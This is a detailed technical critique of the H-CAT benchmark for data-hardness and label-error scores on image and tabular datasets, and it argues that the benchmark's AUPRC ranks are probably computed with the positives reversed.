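| Agreement | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| ALLSH | 8 | 8.8 | 9.2 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Forgetting count | 9.2 | 9.5 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| GraNd | 11 | 13 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 8.2 | 10 |
| EL2N | 12 | 10 | 12 | 6.6 | 12 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Mean loss | 13 | 11 | 13 | 4.4 | 13 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

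For uniform errors, AUM came first and Data-IQ second in all four setups, which fits the prediction that margin would do slightly better than confidence. Agreement, ALLSH and the forgetting count did poorly, as predicted, and VoG did somewhat better than predicted.

Mean loss, EL2N and GraNd rank low, although all three were predicted to find uniform errors about as well as confidence does. At any one epoch, the loss is the negative logarithm of the same probability that Data-IQ averages, so the two put the examples in the same order. Averaging over epochs can change that order, but it seems unlikely to move a score from second place to last. Mean loss ranks joint second on MNIST with LeNet when the scores are compared by AUROC instead of AUPRC. The low AUPRC ranks are therefore weak evidence that these scores miss wrong labels, and they may reflect how the toolkit computed AUPRC. Mean loss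 does rank close to the leaders on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18.

The scores ranked in nearly the same order on asymmetric errors. AUM came first in three setups, but Data-IQ beat it on MNIST with ResNet-18 (rank 1.2 against 2.6). On adjacent errors, Data-IQ came first in three setups and AUM in the fourth. All these scores were predicted to weaken together as errors concentrate on fewer classes. An unchanged order is compatible with that prediction, but ranks cannot confirm it.

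Instance-dependent errors did change the order of the scores. Prototypicality came first in both LeNet setups, the ones in which H-CAT ranked it. With ResNet-18, Cleanlab came first on MNIST and Data-IQ on CIFAR-10. Data-IQ ranked above AUM in all four setups, although the prediction was that AUM might do better. On CIFAR-10 with LeNet, five scores had mean ranks between 4.8 and 5.8, so their order must have changed often as the share of errors changed.

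Seedat and colleagues attribute prototypicality's success to its use of similarity between classes in feature space. A car labelled "truck" still has the features of a car, so it lies far from the average truck even if the network gives "truck" a fairly high probability. Planted errors are probably easier to find this way than real ones. The rules relabel cars at random, so most cars labelled "truck" look like ordinary cars, whereas annotators tend to mislabel boxy cars, whose features lie closer to the average truck.

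### Noisy, altered and unrelated images

| Score | Noise: MNIST, LeNet | Noise: MNIST, ResNet | Noise: CIFAR, LeNet | Noise: CIFAR, ResNet | Far OOD: MNIST, LeNet | Far OOD: MNIST, ResNet | Far OOD: CIFAR, LeNet | Far OOD: CIFAR, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 1.4 | 1.4 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Data-IQ | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Cleanlab | 4 | 5 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 5 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
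| Prototypicality | 7 | – | 7.4 | – | 4.4 | – | 1.8 | – |
| VoG | 13 | 12 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 7.6 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Agreement | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| ALLSH | 6.4 | 6.8 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5.6 |
| Forgetting count | 8.8 | 8 | 8.8 | 8 | 10 | 8.6 | 10 | 9.2 |
| GraNd | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9.8 | 11 | 10 | 7.8 | 9.6 |
| EL2N | 12 | 10 | 11 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |
| Mean loss | 11 | 9.6 | 12 | 10 | 13 | 12 | 13 | 12 |

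The results matched the predictions most clearly on far OOD images. Agreement ranked first or second in every setup, Data-IQ stayed between second and fourth, and AUM fell to between sixth and ninth. H-CAT doesn't test whether very large logits caused AUM's low ranks, a risk included in the predictions.

Which scores did well on far OOD images also depended on the dataset. ALLSH did best when the unrelated images were photographs among digits, but ranked about seventh when they were digits among photographs and the network was LeNet. Prototypicality and VoG did well in that setup, with ranks of 1.8 and 3.

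On noisy images, AUM ranked first in three setups and ALLSH in the fourth. On images with altered textures, AUM, Data-IQ, ALLSH and Cleanlab each ranked first in one of the four setups. This broadly fits the prediction that whether a method uses the label would matter little for near OOD images, since AUM and Data-IQ use it and ALLSH doesn't.

By AUPRC, VoG ranked last or joint last on noisy images in all four setups. The prediction was that it would detect them weakly to moderately well. The AUPRC ranking may be misleading here too, because VoG ranked first or second by AUROC on noisy MNIST images.

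### Shifted and magnified images

The appendix's summary diagram for magnified images has exactly the same numbers as the one for altered textures, so these ranks come from the separate results for each dataset and network.

| Score | Shift: MNIST, LeNet | Shift: MNIST, ResNet | Shift: CIFAR, LeNet | Shift: CIFAR, ResNet | Zoom: MNIST, LeNet | Zoom: MNIST, ResNet | Zoom: CIFAR, LeNet | Zoom: CIFAR, ResNet |
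|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | 2.8 | 1 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 3 | 3.6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Data-IQ | 3.2 | 2 | 2.4 | 4 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Cleanlab | 4.2 | 4.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4 | 3.8 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Prototypicality | 1 | – | 5.8 | – | 1 | – | 8 | – |
| VoG | 11 | 9 | 9 | 6.2 | 10 | 11 | 7 | 12 |
| Agreement | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 6 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| ALLSH | 7.6 | 6 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 9 | 3.4 | 5 | 6 |
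| Forgetting count | 8.8 | 8 | 11 | 8.8 | 8 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 8 |
| GraNd | 11 | 11 | 8.8 | 11 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| EL2N | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Mean loss | 12 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 | 9 |

No score was best in every setup. Prototypicality came first for both kinds of atypical image on MNIST with LeNet, but it ranked only 5.8 and 8 on CIFAR-10 with the same network. AUM came first in three setups, and agreement, Cleanlab and Data-IQ each came first in one. Data-IQ's first place, on magnified MNIST images with ResNet-18, means little because six scores, including the Data Maps duplicate, had mean ranks between 2.8 and 4 there.

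The CIFAR-10 results support the prediction that every score would be weak to moderate at finding atypical images. For shifted CIFAR-10 images with ResNet-18, the AUROC heatmap's colour scale ends at about 0.6, where chance is 0.5. AUM had the best rank there, 1.2, but all the scores did poorly. Shifted MNIST digits were easier to find with LeNet, where the scale runs close to 1. MNIST digits are all centred in the frame, so a shifted digit stands out, while the objects in CIFAR-10 photographs already vary in position.

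### X-rays and tables

On chest X-rays with uniform errors, AUM and Data-IQ tied for the best rank, 2, Cleanlab ranked 3, and mean loss was last again. On both noisy and far OOD X-rays, ALLSH ranked 1 and VoG ranked 2, while AUM fell to 8.2 on the noisy images and 7.2 on the far OOD ones. VoG had the best rank on shifted X-rays, 2.8, and prototypicality had the best rank on magnified ones, 3.

Seedat and colleagues conclude that their findings hold on X-rays and attribute the differences in rank to running fewer seeds. That seems too generous for the corrupted images. For noise, VoG rose from last place to second, and AUM fell from first in most of the earlier setups to tenth. Fewer seeds would add scatter, but these changes are large and in the same direction for two kinds of image.

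On Covertype, Cleanlab led for all three kinds of label error (ranks of 1.4 to 1.6), followed by Data-IQ. Prototypicality led for rows with noise (1) and far OOD rows (1.6), and agreement led for atypical rows (1.6). The forgetting count ranked 1.8 for far OOD rows, contrary to the prediction that it would be weak there.

The Diabetes130US results are probably not usable. Nine scores (Cleanlab, Data-IQ, Data Maps, the noise detector, EL2N, the forgetting count, GraNd, loss and VoG) rank in alphabetical order for all six types of hardness. For uniform errors, their ranks are 3.2, 4.2, 5.2, 6.2, 7.2, 8.2, 9.2, 10 and 11. Nine scores can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so chance is an unlikely explanation. More likely, these scores had equal AUPRC values on this dataset and the ranking program broke the ties by name. This would also explain the constant gap between Data-IQ and Data Maps on images.

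### The authors' conclusions

Seedat and colleagues find that uniform errors and far OOD examples are much easier to detect than instance-dependent errors and atypical examples. They recommend scores based on training dynamics and confidence (Data Maps, Data-IQ and AUM) as the best general choice when the type of hardness in a dataset is unknown.

The image results largely support this advice, though more strongly for wrong labels than for other subtypes. AUM or Data-IQ came first in 22 of the 36 combinations of subtype, dataset and network, including 13 of the 16 that involved wrong labels and 9 of the other 20. Data-IQ was steadier, with a mean rank never worse than 4.8, while AUM's reached 9 for far OOD images. Confidence or agreement would therefore be a better choice than AUM for a dataset expected to contain unrelated images.

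Seedat and colleagues suggest choosing a score to suit the type of hardness, when that type is known. They recommend prototypicality for instance-dependent errors, but they recommend distance and divergence scores, such as prototypicality and ALLSH, mainly for changes to the inputs. These recommendations are in tension because instance-dependent errors change the labels, not the inputs.

The H-CAT paper also reports that scores within one family don't differ significantly, and concludes that the choice of family matters more than the choice of score. However, its test compares mean ranks over so few measurements that only a large difference could be significant. The families are also loosely defined. The paper groups GraNd and VoG together as gradient scores, though they use different gradients and ranked 11th and 6th for uniform errors on MNIST with LeNet.

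They also conclude that gradient scores such as GraNd do well when few examples are hard but do worse as the share of hard examples grows, and that all scores become much less reliable as that share approaches half. They advise using hardness scores only when the share is low. The predictions were also that every score would weaken, though less for uniform errors than for concentrated ones.

The evidence for how much the scores weaken is doubtful, because H-CAT's AUPRC values are hard to reconcile with its AUROC values. For shifted CIFAR-10 pictures and LeNet, the AUPRC heatmap reaches about 0.9 and the AUROC heatmap only about 0.7. If the shifted pictures, at most 25% of the data, were the positives, an AUPRC of 0.9 would require an AUROC of at least 0.86. Both values are possible if H-CAT counted the easy examples as the positives. Even a random ranking's AUPRC would then fall from 0.9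 to 0.5 as the share of hard examples rose from 10% to 50%, because it would equal one minus that share.

### Two types of hardness at once

Real datasets can contain pictures that are both corrupted and wrongly labelled, since annotators are more likely to mislabel blurry pictures. Seedat and colleagues therefore combined instance-dependent label errors with image noise in one experiment and with altered textures in another. The ranks are averages over the setups.

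| Score | Instance errors and noise | Instance errors and altered texture |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| Agreement | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Data-IQ | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Prototypicality | 4 | 3.9 |
| ALLSH | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| AUM | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| GraNd | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Forgetting count | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Mean loss | 11 | 11 |
| EL2N | 12 | 12 |
| VoG | 12 | 13 |

They conclude that scores which do well on each type separately also do well on the combination, which fits the results for Cleanlab and Data-IQ. Scores that do well on only one type are less predictable. VoG ranked between 4.6 and 6.6 on instance-dependent errors alone, and near the bottom on both noise alone and the combination. Prototypicality ranked first or close to it on label errors, around 7 on noise, and in between on the combination.

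A high rank in this experiment doesn't show that a score can tell a wrong label from a corrupted image, because an image with both problems only has to rank above clean images, and either problem could cause that.

### Severity

Although H-CAT treats each example as either hard or easy, Seedat and colleagues also compared mild and severe versions of three changes: magnifying pictures by 2 or 10 times, shifting them by 5 or 20 pixels, and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 or 2. Every score they plotted moved further towards "hard" when the change was more severe, by up to about 70%. Gradient-based and loss-based scores changed most and probability-based scores least.

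All the scores moved in the right direction, which is a useful check. But the percentage changes are a poor guide to which score is more sensitive, because they depend on each score's scale. If the probability of the given label falls from 0.5 to 0.3, confidence falls by 40% while the loss rises by 74%, from 0.69 to 1.20. AUM can be negative or close to zero, where percentage changes are hard to interpret. Comparing how well each score detected the mild and severe versions would have been a fairer test.

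The severe versions also look more like out-of-distribution inputs whose labels no longer fit than like the rare but valid examples they were meant to represent. Magnifying a 32 × 32 image ten times leaves an area of about 3 × 3 original pixels, which is rarely enough to recognise a dog. Shifting the image by 20 pixels removes more than 60% of its width or height.

### What planted examples leave out

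Planting has a large advantage because the experimenter knows exactly which examples are hard. It loses little realism for uniform label errors but a good deal for atypical examples. When 25% of a CIFAR-10 training set is altered, 12,500 pictures have all been shifted or magnified in the same way. A real rare breed may have a dozen pictures in the dataset, and each rare case is unusual in its own way. A score that finds the shifted pictures might therefore miss the rare breeds, or find them more easily.

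The benchmark also treats every unaltered image as easy, so an atypical photograph that a score correctly ranks near the top counts as a false alarm.

Seedat and colleagues acknowledge that no benchmark can cover every form of hardness, and that users can't determine from the scores or H-CAT which type a dataset contains. Except in the combined experiment, each run contains only one type of planted example, so it doesn't test how a score ranks wrong labels against rare valid pictures. These runs show which score finds more of the planted errors when nothing else unusual has been added.

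Label errors can be planted more realistically. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, point out that synthetic instance-dependent errors usually have no stated source of ambiguity. Their method corrupts an image by a known amount and has a varied pool of voters label the corrupted version. A wrong label then arises because the image was hard to read, and the experimenter knows the type and severity of the corruption. Tests that use H-CAT's rules cannot show whether a score misses such errors.

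## How far the benchmark ranking can be trusted

H-CAT's recommendations are based on AUPRC ranks. Seedat and colleagues also reported AUROC ranks for the same image runs, and the two rankings differ sharply for mean loss, EL2N, GraNd and VoG. The low AUPRC ranks of these four scores probably reflect how the toolkit computed the metric more than how well the scores find hard examples.

### Ranks by AUPRC and by AUROC

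These are some of the largest gaps:

| Hard examples | Dataset and network | Score | Rank by AUPRC | Rank by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | MNIST, LeNet | Mean loss | 13 | 2.8 |
| Uniform errors | MNIST, LeNet | EL2N | 12 | 6.2 |
| Instance-dependent errors | CIFAR-10, LeNet | EL2N | 11 | 2 |
| Noisy images | MNIST, ResNet-18 | VoG | 12 | 1 |

Some disagreement between the AUPRC and AUROC rankings is normal. AUPRC gives more weight to mistakes near the top of a score's ranking, so a score that puts a few hundred correctly labelled images of rare dogs above the mislabelled images can drop in the benchmark under AUPRC but not under AUROC. McDermott and colleagues add that AUPRC favours improvements in groups where positives are common, so it would favour a score that does well on the classes with the most label errors.

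Neither effect can explain the result for mean loss. AUROC and AUPRC depend only on the order in which a score puts the examples, and mean loss and Data-IQ's confidence put them in almost the same order because both average the same probabilities. On uniform errors with MNIST and LeNet, both rank 2.8 by AUROC. By AUPRC, however, Data-IQ ranks 2.4 and mean loss ranks last, behind the forgetting count, which is last by AUROC.

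The table averages the printed ranks over all 36 combinations of subtype, dataset and network. Its second column follows the documentation of Seedat and colleagues. Prototypicality is left out because it has almost no ranks with ResNet-18.

| Score | A high value means | Average rank by AUPRC | Average rank by AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-IQ | Easy | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| AUM | Easy | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| Cleanlab | Easy | 4.0 | 5.3 |
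| Agreement | Easy | 4.8 | 7.1 |
| ALLSH | Hard | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| VoG | Hard | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Forgetting count | Hard | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| GraNd | Hard | 10.2 | 7.9 |
| Mean loss | Hard | 11.3 | 5.6 |
| EL2N | Hard | 11.4 | 5.3 |

The four scores whose high values mean "easy" rank in the top four by AUPRC. Ranking by AUROC instead moves mean loss and EL2N up about six places, level with Cleanlab.

Small differences in rank mean little under either metric. For 13 scores and five measurements (the five shares of hard examples), the standard error of the difference between two mean ranks is $\sqrt{13 \cdot 14/(6 \cdot 5)} = 2.46$. Two mean ranks must therefore differ by about 4.8 to be significant at the 5% level, even without correcting for the 78 pairwise comparisons. The gap between AUM and Data-IQ on uniform errors is far smaller, but the changes for mean loss and EL2N between the two metrics are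 larger.

### An upper limit on AUPRC

The heatmaps provide a separate check. For ResNet-18 on shifted CIFAR-10 images, the colour scale ends at about 0.6 for AUROC and reaches about 0.9 for AUPRC. At most 25% of the images in these runs were hard. If AUPRC measures how well a score finds the hard images, no ranking can have both values, for the reason given below.

Go down a ranking from the hardest example. Let $\pi$ be the share of hard examples in the data, $t$ the share of them found so far, and $f(t)$ the share of easy examples ranked above that point. The precision there is

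$$P(t) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi)\,f(t)}$$

AUPRC is the area under $P$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, and AUROC is one minus the area under $f$. A ranking with an AUROC of $A$ therefore has a fixed amount of error, $1-A$, to distribute along the list. Two properties of the formula determine the distribution that keeps precision highest:

- The first easy examples placed above a hard one lower the precision more than later ones do, so it is best to concentrate the error in one stretch of the ranking.
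- Having every easy example above the current point costs least precision when $t$ is large, so that stretch should come at the end.

The best possible ranking thus starts with a share $A$ of the hard examples, continues with all the easy ones, and ends with the remaining hard ones. Its precision is 1 up to $t = A$, and after that $f(t) = 1$. Adding the two parts gives the limit:

$$\text{AUPRC} \;\le\; A + \int_A^1 \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + 1 - \pi}\,dt \;=\; 1 + \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\,\ln\bigl(1 - \pi(1-A)\bigr)$$

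With $\pi = 0.25$ and $A = 0.6$, the limit on AUPRC is $1 + 3\ln 0.9 = 0.68$. It is lower for smaller shares of hard examples, at 0.63 for 10% and 0.62 for 5%. The AUPRC of real scores would be well below the limit, since no ordinary score puts 60% of the shifted images at the very top and the other 40% at the very bottom. If the scores of hard and easy images follow two bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.6 corresponds to an AUPRC of about 0.33. The 0.9 in the heatmap is above the limit, so it cannot be the AUPRC for finding shifted images.

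Even a weak score has a high AUPRC for finding the easy images, because they make up 75% to 95% of the data. Swapping the two classes and reversing the ranking leaves AUROC at 0.6, but with the same two bell curves, AUPRC is 0.81 when 25% of the images are hard and 0.96 when 5% are.

### The likely cause

If H-CAT's evaluation code counts easy examples as the positives when it computes AUPRC, and does not reverse the scores whose high values mean "hard", then Data-IQ and AUM would have the correct direction, but mean loss, EL2N and GraNd would be reversed. For those three, AUPRC would measure how well a high score identifies an easy example.

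If this explanation is right, the better a score really is, the worse it should do when reversed. The ranks for wrong labels fit this closely. Seedat and colleagues tested 16 combinations of error type, dataset and network. In 11 of them, the order of mean loss, EL2N and GraNd by AUPRC is the exact reverse of their order by AUROC. In two more, the order is also reversed, apart from a tie between mean loss and GraNd. If the two orders were unrelated, an exact reversal would occur in about one in six combinations.

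Weak scores should also rank better by AUPRC than by AUROC, because a near-random ranking beats a good ranking in reverse order. As expected, the forgetting count ranks about two places better by AUPRC on average and ALLSH about three, although high values of both mean "hard".

The best evidence is an exception, the results for uniform errors in CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, where AUPRC and AUROC agree. Mean loss ranks 4.4 by AUPRC and 3.6 by AUROC, and EL2N ranks 6.6 and 6. Among the AUPRC heatmaps for images, only the one for these results has a colour-scale label as low as 0.25. The others have none below 0.4. If easy examples are the positives and at most half of the data is hard, even a completely reversed ranking has an AUPRC of at least $1 + \ln 0.5 = 0.31$. Values of 0.25 are possible only if the hard examples are the positives, so Seedat and colleagues probably computed these results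 differently from the others.

This explanation does not account for all the results. According to the documentation, a high prototypicality score means "hard", yet prototypicality does well on instance-dependent errors by both metrics, so the code must either treat it correctly or store it the other way round. The AUPRC scale for the shifted CIFAR-10 images also extends down to 0.5, slightly below the 0.54 that a completely reversed ranking would get with 25% hard images. The toolkit may therefore handle the scores in more than one way.

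All of this is an inference from printed ranks and colour scales. Neither the paper nor the documentation in *Hardness Characterization Analysis Toolkit (H-CAT)* states which examples count as positives. A rerun could settle the question by reversing scores where needed so that a high value always means "hard", counting the planted examples as positives, and recomputing both metrics. The toolkit returns the raw scores needed to do this.

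The AUROC ranks may hide which direction a score points. None of the AUROC heatmaps shows a value below 0.5, although some scores, especially VoG, can point the wrong way for some types of hard example. This would happen if the code took whichever direction gave the higher AUROC. If so, a first place for VoG on noisy MNIST images would show that it separates noisy images from clean ones, but not whether noisy images score high or low. Someone cleaning an unlabelled mixture has to know the direction in advance. This affects mean loss and EL2N much less, because their direction isn't in doubt.

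### Conclusions that hold by AUROC

The advice to use confidence or margin when the type of hardness is unknown still holds when scores are ranked by AUROC instead of AUPRC, but their lead is smaller. Data-IQ and AUM still have the best average ranks. One of them comes first, alone or tied with the other, in 13 of the 16 combinations that involve wrong labels, the same number as by AUPRC. In the 20 combinations with changed images, they come first in only 3, compared with 9 by AUPRC. Their advantage is therefore mostly in finding wrong labels.

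EL2N is an exception to the conclusion that scores designed to save computation are uncompetitive. On instance-dependent errors, it has the best AUROC rank for MNIST with ResNet-18 and for CIFAR-10 with LeNet, though in the first case it leads Data-IQ by only 0.2 of a rank. GraNd also improves, but stays in the lower half of the table for most error types.

AUPRC may also explain why Seedat and colleagues found that GraNd falls behind as the share of hard examples grows. With easy examples as the positives, a reversed ranking has an AUPRC of 0.74 when 10% of the data is hard, but only 0.31 when half of it is. The AUROC heatmaps would be a better test, but they show values only as colours.

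For far OOD images, the AUROC ranks match the AUPRC ranks almost exactly. Agreement ranks between 1 and 2.2 in all four setups, Data-IQ between 2.4 and 4.2, and AUM between 7.8 and 11. These results support the warning against AUM for datasets that contain unrelated images. VoG has a moderate AUPRC rank on MNIST, but its AUROC rank there is 12 with LeNet and 11 with ResNet-18.

The evidence for prototypicality on instance-dependent errors becomes weaker. Prototypicality still comes first with MNIST and LeNet, but with CIFAR-10 and LeNet it ties with AUM at 3, behind EL2N.

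The AUROC heatmaps also support the finding that some types of hard example are harder to detect than others. The table gives the highest label on each heatmap's colour scale, which is roughly the highest AUROC any score reached at any proportion of hard examples. The labels are up to 0.2 apart, so the true maximum can be somewhat higher.

| Type | MNIST, LeNet | MNIST, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, LeNet | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
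|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform errors | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Asymmetric errors | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Instance-dependent errors | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noisy images | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Altered textures | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Far OOD images | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Shifted images | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Magnified images | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Far OOD images and random label errors are the easiest to find, and atypical images in CIFAR-10 are among the hardest. The gap between uniform and instance-dependent errors is less certain. The tutorial's rules leave some classes unchanged, which may limit AUROC on instance-dependent errors to about 0.9, and 0.8 would be close to that limit.

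Seedat and colleagues reported only AUPRC results for the chest X-rays, the two tabular datasets and the runs that combined two types of hardness. The low ranks of mean loss and EL2N in those experiments have the same weakness, and there are no AUROC ranks to check them against.

### Metrics without a threshold

Even a correct AUPRC or AUROC would not show how well a score performs when a user flags a given number of examples. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) criticises earlier comparisons for testing a new method against only one or two others, for tuning the methods unevenly, and for using metrics that don't fix the number of examples to flag. H-CAT has the third fault, but it avoids the first and probably the second, since all 13 scores come from the same training runs with the same settings.

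The two rankings used for the AUPRC limit both have an AUROC of 0.6, with 25% of the images hard. If a user flags the top 10% of the list, all the flagged images are hard in the best possible ranking, but only about 38% are in the ranking from two bell curves. A benchmark that reported precision at a few fixed list lengths would separate these cases. It would also make it easier to notice a calculation done the wrong way round, because a share of correct flags far below chance stands out.

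### Agreement between repeated runs

A score is of little use for checking labels if a second training run flags different examples. Seedat and colleagues tested this by retraining the network on the same data and planted examples with a different random seed, then computing the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores. The correlation is 1 if both runs rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

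Confidence, margin, loss and prototypicality had the highest correlations across all types of hard example. The results appear only in bar charts, and most of the axes start at 0.25 or 0.4. Mean loss is among the most stable scores but also among the worst by AUPRC. This would happen if mean loss ranked the examples well but was entered into the metric in reverse order. Random noise can't explain it, because a very noisy score would not be stable.

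Seedat and colleagues made the same comparison between LeNet and ResNet-18, and between training for 10 and 20 epochs. In both cases the correlations were similar to those between repeated runs, and the same scores were the most stable. To explain the result for epochs, they cite earlier evidence that most of the variation in training dynamics occurs before epoch 10. Part of the agreement between 10 and 20 epochs may also arise because the two averages share their first ten epochs, if both come from runs with the same seed.

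High correlations on these datasets are easier to reach than they seem, because the planted examples raise them. Suppose that a score ranks every planted example above every other one, but orders the examples within each group at random. Two runs then agree on nothing except which group an example belongs to. If the planted examples make up a share $p$ of the data, the average ranks of the two groups always lie half the length of the list apart, and the correlation between the runs is

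$$\rho = \frac{p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac14}{\tfrac1{12}} = 3p(1-p)$$

Here 1/12 is the variance of ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the numerator is the part of that variance between the two groups. The correlation is 0.27 when 10% of the examples are hard, 0.56 when 25% are, and 0.75 when half are. Stability in H-CAT therefore partly measures how well a score detects hard examples. A score can correlate at 0.75 between runs and still rank a different set of wrong labels at the top each time.

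The correlation also covers the whole dataset, while someone who rechecks 500 labels looks at only the top 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Two rankings can agree on which half of the data is easy but share few of their top 500 examples.

### Single runs and averages over runs

H-CAT trains each setup three times, but it computes GraNd and EL2N separately for each run and averages the resulting ranks instead of the scores. This estimates how well a single-run score does on average, not how well a score averaged over three runs would do.

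Noise between training runs can lower a score's AUROC. Suppose that, after averaging over very many runs, the scores of mislabelled and correctly labelled examples follow two bell curves whose centres lie two standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then 0.92. If each run adds random noise as large as the spread within each group, the AUROC from a single run drops to 0.84. Averaging over ten runs raises it to 0.91. GraNd seems to have about this much noise in untrained networks, where scores from two runs have a correlation of only about 0.5.

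Confidence, mean loss and AUM average over the epochs of one run, which removes some of the same noise without extra training, as Pleiss and colleagues found for margins. This averaging reduces the effect of recent batches more than that of the random starting weights, which lasts throughout the run. If H-CAT took EL2N from a single epoch, as one of its two descriptions suggests, it compared an averaged score with an unaveraged one, and the ranking is weaker evidence about the two formulas than it appears.

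The changes in rank that Kwok and colleagues found between five-run averages would be larger between single runs. If the noise in different runs is independent, it is about $\sqrt5 \approx 2.2$ times as large in single-run scores, so the typical example would move very roughly 3,000 to 11,000 places out of 50,000, instead of 1,500 to 5,000. These movements need not lower AUROC much, because swapping two mislabelled examples leaves it unchanged. They matter more to someone checking a list of suspect examples, because the list depends on the seed.

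Kirsch's replication concerns a different risk, an error in the code, such as the bug behind the original result for GraNd before training. The formulas gave a reason to doubt that result. An untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so the length of the prediction error is about $\sqrt{0.9^2 + 9 \times 0.1^2} = 0.95$ for every example, whatever its label. Any differences in GraNd before training therefore come from the inputs and the random weights, and GraNd cannot separate a car labelled "truck" from the same car labelled "automobile".

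Kirsch found the error by rerunning the experiment in more than one codebase. H-CAT's evaluation should be rerun in the same way for a similar reason, since its ranks for mean loss and confidence disagree in a way that the formulas rule out.

### AUM, EL2N and forgetting counts as networks are added

A more direct test of how many runs a score needs comes from Pukowski and Osmani (2025), in *Identifying Key Challenges of Hardness-Based Resampling*. They wanted to give hard classes more training data and easy classes less, and they needed a score that would not change its answer every time they trained another network. They trained groups of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 200 epochs each, ten to twenty times as long as H-CAT's runs, and compared AUM, EL2N and the forgetting count in these steps:

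1. Average each example's score over $j$ networks.
2. List the examples that the score would remove from the dataset, for a given percentage to remove.
3. Add one more network to the average and make the list again.
4. Compute the share of the list that has changed.

If the list holds 15,000 examples and 600 of them are new after adding a network, the change is 4%. Pukowski and Osmani also measured how much each added network changed the number of examples assigned to each class.

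AUM was the most stable across the whole range from easy to hard examples, and it needed the fewest networks. EL2N ranked hard examples inconsistently, and the forgetting count ranked easy ones inconsistently. Both weaknesses fit the formulas. The hardest examples have nearly equal EL2N scores, so a tiny change reorders them. Many easy examples have a forgetting count of zero, so if an extra network forgets one of them once, that example moves past thousands of others.

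EL2N's instability matters more for finding wrong labels than the forgetting count's weakness, because the suspected examples are at the hard end of the ranking. EL2N can still have a good AUROC in H-CAT, because AUROC doesn't depend on how the wrong labels are ordered relative to each other. But a user who checks only the top of the list would notice the instability.

This test measures how quickly an average settles, not whether it is right. The changes shrink for any score because each added network makes up a smaller part of the average, one half for the second network and one tenth for the tenth. Pukowski and Osmani note that no independent measure of an individual example's hardness exists, so they judge the scores by their effect on later steps.

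The three scores also select different examples for removal. Replacing AUM with EL2N or the forgetting count changed between 10% and 60% of the removed examples, depending on how much of the dataset Pukowski and Osmani removed. Two random lists that each contain 40% of a dataset differ in about 60% of their members, while two that each contain 90% differ in only about 10%. A change of 10% could therefore mean close agreement between two scores or no more agreement than chance, depending on the percentage removed.

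## Telling wrong labels from rare but correct examples

The H-CAT experiments don't test whether a score ranks wrong labels above rare but valid pictures. This matters to anyone who deletes the examples a score flags. The 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* warns that filtering out rare valid examples as outliers can make a model worse at handling the variety within a class.

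Averaging a label's probability over epochs can hide the difference between a wrong label and a rare but correct example. Suppose a truck photographed from behind and a car are both labelled "truck". Over four epochs, a network gives that label probabilities of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for the truck, and 0.20 at every epoch for the car. Both pictures have an average confidence of 0.20, although by the last epoch the network has learned the truck and still gives the car's label a low probability.

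### The direction of change

In *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, Pan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the way confidence changes during training, which is lost when scores are averaged over epochs. At each epoch they record the gaps between the probability of the given label and that of each other class. If all the gaps tend to rise, they treat the label as probably correct. They reason that networks learn shared patterns first, so early in training the probability of an image's true class rises faster than that of any other class, even while it is still low.

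The Mann–Kendall test checks whether a gap is rising by comparing, across every pair of epochs, how often the later value is higher with how often it is lower. For the ordinary truck and the atypical truck among the four example pictures, the gap rises in all six pairs of epochs. For the mislabelled car and the blurred vehicle, it rises in three pairs, falls in two and ties in one. Variability ignores direction, so it would be the same for a probability that fell from 0.9 to 0.2 as for one that rose through the same values.

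Pan and colleagues illustrate the pattern on CIFAR-10N-Worst, a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by paid annotators, with about 40% of the labels wrong. They looked at images whose loss, averaged over the first 30 epochs, was above 1.2. For correctly labelled dogs, the probability of "dog" rose faster than that of any other class. For cats labelled "dog", the probability of "cat" rose only slightly faster than that of "dog". Because the difference between the group averages is so small, the test probably misjudges many individual images. The test also has to run before the network memorises the wrong labels, because memorisation makes their gaps rise too.

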